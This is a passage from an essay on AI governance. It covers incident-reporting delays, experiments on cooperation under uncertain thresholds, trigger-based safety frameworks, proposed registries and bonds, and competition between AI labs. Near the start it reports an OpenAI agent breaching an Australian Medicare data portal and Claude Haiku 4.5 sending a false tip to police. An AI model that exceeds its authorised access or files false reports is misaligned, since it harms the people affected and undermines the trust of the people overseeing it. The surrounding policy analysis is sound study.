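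Outsiders have learned of incidents much more slowly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

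Neither incident did much direct damage, but both show how long it can take for an incident to be noticed or reported. In the earlier warning-time example with a danger that doubles every four months, a three-month delay would use up a quarter of the warning time. A legal duty to report incidents would help only when a company already knows what happened, so companies would also need to search their records for incidents they missed.

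### When nobody knows where disaster begins

A trigger can also fail because people don't know how much danger is too much. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) tested a similar problem in laboratory games about climate change. In groups of ten, each person could contribute money to prevent a disaster that would harm them all. Groups that knew exactly how much they needed to contribute usually prevented it. When the required amount could be anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

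An invented example shows why. Suppose each of ten countries would lose 30 points in a disaster, and each gives up 1 point for every unit of restraint it provides. If everyone knows that 100 units will prevent the disaster, and nine countries have already provided 90 in total, the tenth has an excellent reason to provide the last 10, because it would give up 10 points to avoid losing 30.

Now suppose the required amount could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. One extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.3 to the country that pays for it, which is less than the price of 1, but it is worth 3 to the ten countries together. Each country therefore hopes that the others will pay. If r is the width of the range, paying for another unit is worthwhile for a single country only when

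30/r > 1,

which means that the range has to be narrower than 30 units. Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large.

Mengesha thinks AI developers are in a similar position, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable and can't tell how the others would respond. He attributes the collapse of cooperation to uncertainty about either the location or the consequences of the threshold. In the 2012 experiment, however, players still cooperated when they were unsure only about how bad the disaster would be. This suggests that AI companies may not need to agree on whether a loss of control would kill thousands or billions. Learning roughly which capabilities make a loss of control likely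 would help more.

Players in the 2012 games could also propose a joint target and pledge contributions, but the pledges weren't binding. When the threshold was uncertain, players tended to pledge less than their target required and then contribute less than they had pledged. If AI companies behave the same way, even a sincere joint declaration will achieve little unless someone can check and enforce compliance.

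The comparison is limited because the players were students with small sums at stake, whereas AI companies negotiate repeatedly and can watch one another's releases. AI companies also gain more from not cooperating, because one that continues while the others stop could win the market.

### Automatic responses or reassessment

The Astra case partly supports Sarma and colleagues' caution about automatic "trip wires". A literal halt to development might also have stopped the smaller training runs that OpenAI used to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It makes sense for a company to judge which work reduces the danger, but that discretion also let OpenAI interpret its rule in its own favour.

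Sarma and colleagues also expect annual assessments to be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend that companies continuously measure how much of their research is done by AI, in a form they could share if coordination became necessary. A company may not want to be the first to collect these figures, because the figures could help a competitor or attract regulators.

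Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, that would make companies' plans visible without prescribing a single response. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, and each filing would state a threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. Dated filings in a shared format would make any later weakening of a company's plan obvious. Some filings would stay confidential between the authority and the parties that had to work together.

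A company with a good plan could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. It might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $2 billion in lost sales, and the authority has a 50 percent chance of proving a breach. The bond would then have to exceed $4 billion to make keeping the promise worthwhile. A bond that large might lead companies to set triggers so high that they would never have to act. The panel would therefore need to judge the triggers as well as whether companies act on them.

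Mengesha expects companies to resist precise public triggers, which would take away the room that vague plans give them to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. A company also gets back far less from preparing than it puts in, since much of the benefit goes to everyone else. He thinks openness could still improve coordination considerably, even without legal force.

OpenAI's internal alarm offers a compromise between automatic responses and open-ended discussion. Work has to stop unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but people still make the decision. A framework could similarly require that any sign a model might be Critical stops all its training except named safety work, and that the company convince an outside body before resuming. Uncertainty would then prolong the pause, whereas in August 2026 it allowed some development to continue. Anthropic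 has already begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so such a body might not have to rely on the company's word.

### The method or the competition?

Companies have followed their rules most closely when doing so disrupted their business little. Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 let it release its model on schedule, and OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra while it was still selling GPT-6 Astra. When a rule called for a halt to development, OpenAI halted only part of the work. Six decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but competition would produce this behavior.

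The companies' leaders also describe competition as the obstacle. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A report summarised on a Fudan University website concludes that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It recommends that laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification.

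A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning with numbers. Suppose a company believes there is an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, and only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. But three companies can all believe this about themselves, even though at most one of them can be the safest. All three will then carry on, even if slowing down together would raise the chance to 90 percent.

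Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, because companies copy the practices that help a rival recruit good staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing to stay ahead itself, and that the safety standard they are competing to reach is still far too low.

Poor preparation also played a part, alongside competition. OpenAI could have written its Critical standard before it needed one without slowing any model. The EU had a very clear trigger, a calendar date, but postponed it partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and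 August 2028. Most of these duties had been due on August 2, 2026.

Governments can act quickly. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Such action is usually faster than legislation, but companies can't prepare for it unless they know what would trigger it.

A company that committed to a fixed end state would face the same commercial pressure. If it had promised a lasting halt instead of a pause at a certain threshold, it would lose even more by keeping its word while its rivals carried on. It could also go longer without openly breaking its promise, because outsiders would have less to check this year with a distant goal than with a test result. One advantage of a clear end state is that critics could ask whether each revision of a framework brought the goal closer, which they couldn't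 do with an aim as general as building AI safely.

If a law applied the same triggers to every leading developer and an outside body decided when a model had reached them, competition would be a much weaker excuse for not acting. If companies still failed to act under such a law, that would count against adaptive planning itself.
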